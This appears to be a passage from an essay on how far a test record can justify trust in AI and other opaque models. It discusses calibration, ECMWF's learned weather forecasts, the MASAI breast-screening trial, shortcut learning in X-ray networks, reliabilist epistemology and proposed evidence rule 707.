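These limits assume that the tests are independent and that the cases are a random sample of those the model will be used on. If the cases share a cause, as patients who had a disease in the same year do, they amount to fewer independent tests than there are cases.

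### Checking probabilities

Many models give probabilities instead of plain verdicts. A model is *calibrated* if events it gives a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on each of 1,000 days, and each day's weather is independent, it should rain on roughly 670 to 730 of them. If it rains on only 600, the forecaster is overconfident.

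It is easy to be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated. A better forecaster might say 90 per cent on a quarter of the days and 10 per cent on the rest, and also be calibrated. The *Brier score* separates the two. It is the average of

(p − y)<sup>2</sup>,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the first forecaster scores 0.21 while the second scores 0.09. For quantities such as temperature, meteorologists use a relative of the Brier score, the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the squared errors over every threshold that the temperature might exceed.

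A model can look well calibrated overall because its errors cancel out. If it gives probabilities that are too high at one hospital and too low at another, the combined figures may look perfect, so the judge should also check each hospital separately.

### Forecasts that the weather marks every day

Weather forecasting is unusually well suited to this kind of testing, because the outcome arrives within days and no forecaster can influence it. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two systems side by side. The older system, IFS, solves equations for the physics of the atmosphere, while the newer one, AIFS, learned to make predictions from records of past weather. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF put into operation an ensemble version of AIFS, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time to show the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025). According to ECMWF,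 the second version of this ensemble system was trained on data from 1979 to 2024, so each day since its launch has tested it on weather that was not in its training data.

At the launch, ECMWF reported that the learned ensemble beat physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 per cent, despite its coarser grid (31 km compared with 9 km). A later ECMWF scorecard shows improvements of up to 25 per cent, but worse temperature forecasts at a pressure of 100 hectopascals, about 16 km up.

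The scorecard also shows that a model's score depends on what its forecasts are compared with. For the first days of a forecast, AIFS could look less accurate than IFS when ECMWF compared both with its own analysis, a reconstruction of the weather. This disadvantage disappeared when ECMWF used readings from ground stations and balloons instead. The analysis comes partly from IFS, so it may favour IFS forecasts.

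Independent researchers have found more mixed results. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compares forecasts from both systems with observations at weather stations. Without correction, IFS did better in all three regions studied and at every forecast range. But weather services usually correct such forecasts statistically for known local errors, and after correction AIFS did better in the tropics. With one of the two correction methods, there was no significant difference between the systems' performance ten days ahead at about four fifths of the stations.

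An average can also hide the failures that people care about most. ECMWF (2026) therefore counts unusually large errors in temperature forecasts five days ahead. In winter outside the tropics, AIFS typically made 10 to 20 per cent fewer of these errors than IFS, and occasionally 50 per cent fewer, but it was not always better in Europe. So a user in Europe worried about large temperature errors has less reason to prefer AIFS than the general figures suggest. In its spring newsletter, ECMWF (2026) says it wants to combine learned and physical models, not replace one with the other.

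The record for hurricanes is impressive but much shorter. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) describes an August paper in *Nature* that found DeepMind's three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In September, Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that DeepMind's model was predicting storm tracks better than any other publicly available model in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. He reported that its tracks were even more accurate than the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center.

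An average Atlantic season has only about 14 named storms, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share their errors. Hundreds of forecasts may therefore give far less evidence than hundreds of separate storms would. NDTV's *Google DeepMind AI Can Predict Hurricanes Days Earlier Than Current Systems* reports that Google DeepMind's model predicted, five days ahead and with high confidence, that Hurricane Melissa would hit Jamaica as a Category 5 storm in 2025. Forecasters will have to wait a long time for enough storms like Melissa to measure how often such predictions come true. In the meantime, the National Hurricane Center hedges by blending several models. One of its senior officials told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, leaving specialists to decide which to trust.

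### Breast screening in Sweden

A medical model can change what happens to patients, so its record should cover the results of using it as well as its accuracy on stored images. The MASAI trial in Sweden measured the results of using one in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). In the other group, a program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

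Counting the cancers found at screening would miss those everyone overlooked. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. The researchers decided in advance to call AI-supported screening no worse if the data ruled out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20 per cent.

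Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore only just met its limit, and it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. With nearly 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, so even a trial this large depended on fewer than 200 cases.

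The program also saved work. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites an earlier analysis of the trial, in which screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists called back 2.2 per cent of women screened with AI and 2.0 per cent of those screened without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups.

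Gommers and colleagues also found a higher *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening catches. It was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. The other figures give nearly the same result. With AI, screening found 6.4 of every 7.95 cancers, or 80.5 per cent, and without it 5.0 of every 6.76, or 74 per cent. The calculation also shows how sensitivity can rise without helping anyone. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient, and finding more of them raises the sensitivity. The position paper offers the reassurance that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The lower number of interval cancers would be better evidence of benefit, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

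In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial doesn't show how the program performs on its own. It also used version 1.7 of Transpara, a commercial program that has since changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares two versions on the same kind of Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older one, but was no better on interval cancers. A hospital using the newer version would probably select a different set of examinations for two radiologists to read than the trial did.

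### How a good record can mislead

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images came from patients with pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the NIH images. A program that recognised only the hospital, and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, would therefore reach an AUC of about 0.86, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

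Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish the institutions in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. Their pneumonia network reached an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana University. In another experiment, they selected the training images so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one institution as at the other. This improved the network's results on new images from those institutions, but not on images from Indiana.

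Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021) reported a similar failure in networks meant to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Many researchers had taken their positive and negative X-rays from different collections. The networks' AUC was about 0.99 on images from the same sources that hadn't been used in training, but it fell below 0.8 on images from other hospitals. The networks had relied partly on text markers and on how patients held their shoulders.

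The misleading tests in both studies used many fresh images. More images from the same hospitals would only have made the judge more confident in the wrong figure. She needs cases from places that lack the misleading cue, which is hard to arrange if she doesn't know what the cue is. Testing at several unrelated hospitals helps, but it won't reveal a cue that occurs at all of them. Examining the model's workings can also help. Heat maps did not show what the retinal network had learned, but anyone can recognise a metal marker when a heat map highlights the corner of an X-ray.

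A record can also go out of date. ECMWF says it changed both of its forecasting systems in May 2026, so most of the comparisons above describe earlier versions. Success at one forecast range also doesn't carry over to another. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduces experimental learned forecasts for up to six weeks ahead, which will need their own record. Sometimes a system behaves differently because someone is testing it. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. Regulators had a long series of good results, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

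Testing also fails for rare disasters, simply because it would take too long. Aircraft designers are expected to keep catastrophic failures of a system to about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this from experience alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or over 340,000 years of continuous flight. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA used similar arithmetic to argue that testing cannot establish such reliability for software. Engineers have to rely on arguments about how the system works, but the judge has no such arguments for a learned judgment. She can add a safeguard, such as a simple mechanism that stops the machine when a reading goes out of range, and test it separately.

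A model can't build up a test record on some questions because nobody ever learns the answers. Doctors treat the tumours they find, so they can't learn whether a particular woman's tumour would have harmed her. Nor can anyone learn whether a war would have broken out under a different policy. People often use expert opinion in place of the missing answer, but the record then measures how often the model agrees with experts, including when they are wrong. The judge can instead test the model on similar questions that have known answers, but she then has to argue that they are similar enough, which the test results can't show.

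### Can reliability justify trust in an opaque process?

Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is a reason to believe a particular verdict or only a second-best substitute for one. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended the first view for computer simulations, many of which involve too many steps for any person to follow. Their position, *computational reliabilism*, builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone with good eyesight who sees a tree is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about the retina.

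On their account, a researcher can justifiably believe the results of a reliable simulation without being able to follow it. They gave four kinds of grounds for thinking a simulation reliable: checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements, tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, the past successes and failures of similar simulations, and experts' knowledge. Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma later applied the view to medical AI.

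A well-known difficulty for Goldman's theory is that every belief comes from many processes at once. A verdict on an X-ray might come from "this program", "this program reading images from portable machines" or "this program reading images from portable machines at a children's hospital". Each may have a different error rate, so it is unclear which one determines whether the verdict is justified. The natural reply is to use the narrowest description that has enough tests, but narrower descriptions soon have too few. If a program makes no errors on 10,000 X-rays, its overall error rate is probably below 0.03 per cent. If only 30 of those X-rays came from portable machines, its error rate on such images can only be said to be probably below 10 per cent.

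Laurence BonJour raised another objection in 1980. He imagined a man named Norman who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. A reliable process produced the belief, yet it seems irrational. This is a serious problem for the claim that reliability is enough. It matters less for a judge with a test record, because she has the evidence of reliability that Norman lacks. Durán and Formanek likewise ask for grounds for believing that a process is reliable.

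Their account also fits learned models less well than the simulations for which they designed it. IFS contains equations that physicists accept for independent reasons, and programmers can check whether the code solves them. AIFS has no such equations, so trust in it depends more on its record. The argument that a long enough record can make up for this is convincing for tomorrow's temperature, but much less so for a diagnosis at a new hospital, where the pneumonia networks did worse despite their good records.

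Doctors and patients may also object that they need reasons, so that they can contest a verdict or notice when it doesn't apply. The philosopher Alex John London replied in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because it worked, before anyone knew how it relieved pain. But reasons are most useful when two sources disagree. Suppose a program answers a yes-or-no question correctly for about 95 per cent of patients and a doctor for about 90 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, the program will be right in only about two thirds of the cases where they disagree. A hospital could check this by recording which of them turns out to be right in such cases. Even then, a doctor who knows why she disagrees, for example because the patient has an implant that wasn't in the program's training data, has a good reason to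 overrule the program.

### Studies that count only together

American courts deal with a similar problem when an expert draws a conclusion from many studies, none of which supports it alone. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, blamed his lung cancer on his work with fluids containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. His experts relied on experiments with mice and four studies of workers. The trial judge excluded their testimony, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision after examining the studies one at a time. The first study found an excess of lung cancer but did not attribute it to PCBs, the increase in the second was not statistically significant, the third concerned a mineral oil, and the workers in the fourth had also been exposed to other carcinogens. The Court said that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between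 the data and an expert's opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in a partial dissent that scientists may properly reach a conclusion by weighing all the available evidence.

A federal appeals court came closer to Stevens's view in *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011). Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician who had worked with products containing benzene, developed a rare form of leukaemia. The toxicologist Martyn Smith argued that benzene can cause this form, combining studies of workers with evidence about related leukaemias, chromosome damage, and benzene's effects on an enzyme that handles DNA. The trial judge found each line of evidence insufficient and excluded Smith's testimony. The appeals court reversed the decision, holding that the judge was wrong to infer from the insufficiency of each part that the whole was unreliable.

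The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Weak evidence can add up, but only if each piece favours the conclusion at least a little. A study of mineral oil that contained no PCBs has a weight of about zero on the question of whether PCBs cause cancer, so adding more studies like it would not strengthen the case. The appeals court took Smith's evidence to consist of small positive weights. But nobody had put numbers on them, and no test record showed how often conclusions reached this way are true. A jury would have had to rely on Smith's judgment and on the other side's attempts to find fault with it. Milward eventually lost. In 2016 the same court upheld the exclusion of a different expert, who was to testify that benzene had caused Milward's own illness.

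### A rule for evidence from machines

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's opinion must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. An expert who uses an AI system must meet this standard. It is less clear what happens when a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program reports the result without understanding it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) drafted a new Rule 707, which would apply the same standard to AI output that a party presents without an expert.

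The revised draft of May 2026 comes close to computational reliabilism, but with a presumption against opaque systems. Under the committee's note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should in most cases find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this presumption by describing how the system was trained and showing, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. The committee asks courts to consider whether the system was tested in circumstances similar enough to the case at hand, whether the training data represent the population involved, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system. A party would ordinarily need an expert to present all this, although a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

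National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes concerns that the rule's original version would have covered routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, and that poorer litigants could not afford the necessary experts. The Justice Department argued that existing rules already deal with the problem, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, while other lawyers warned that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value.

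The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the revised draft for comment yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that the rule, in any form, was then more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts invited to a meeting in Boston on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary software output. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that there is still no rule that squarely prevents a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.
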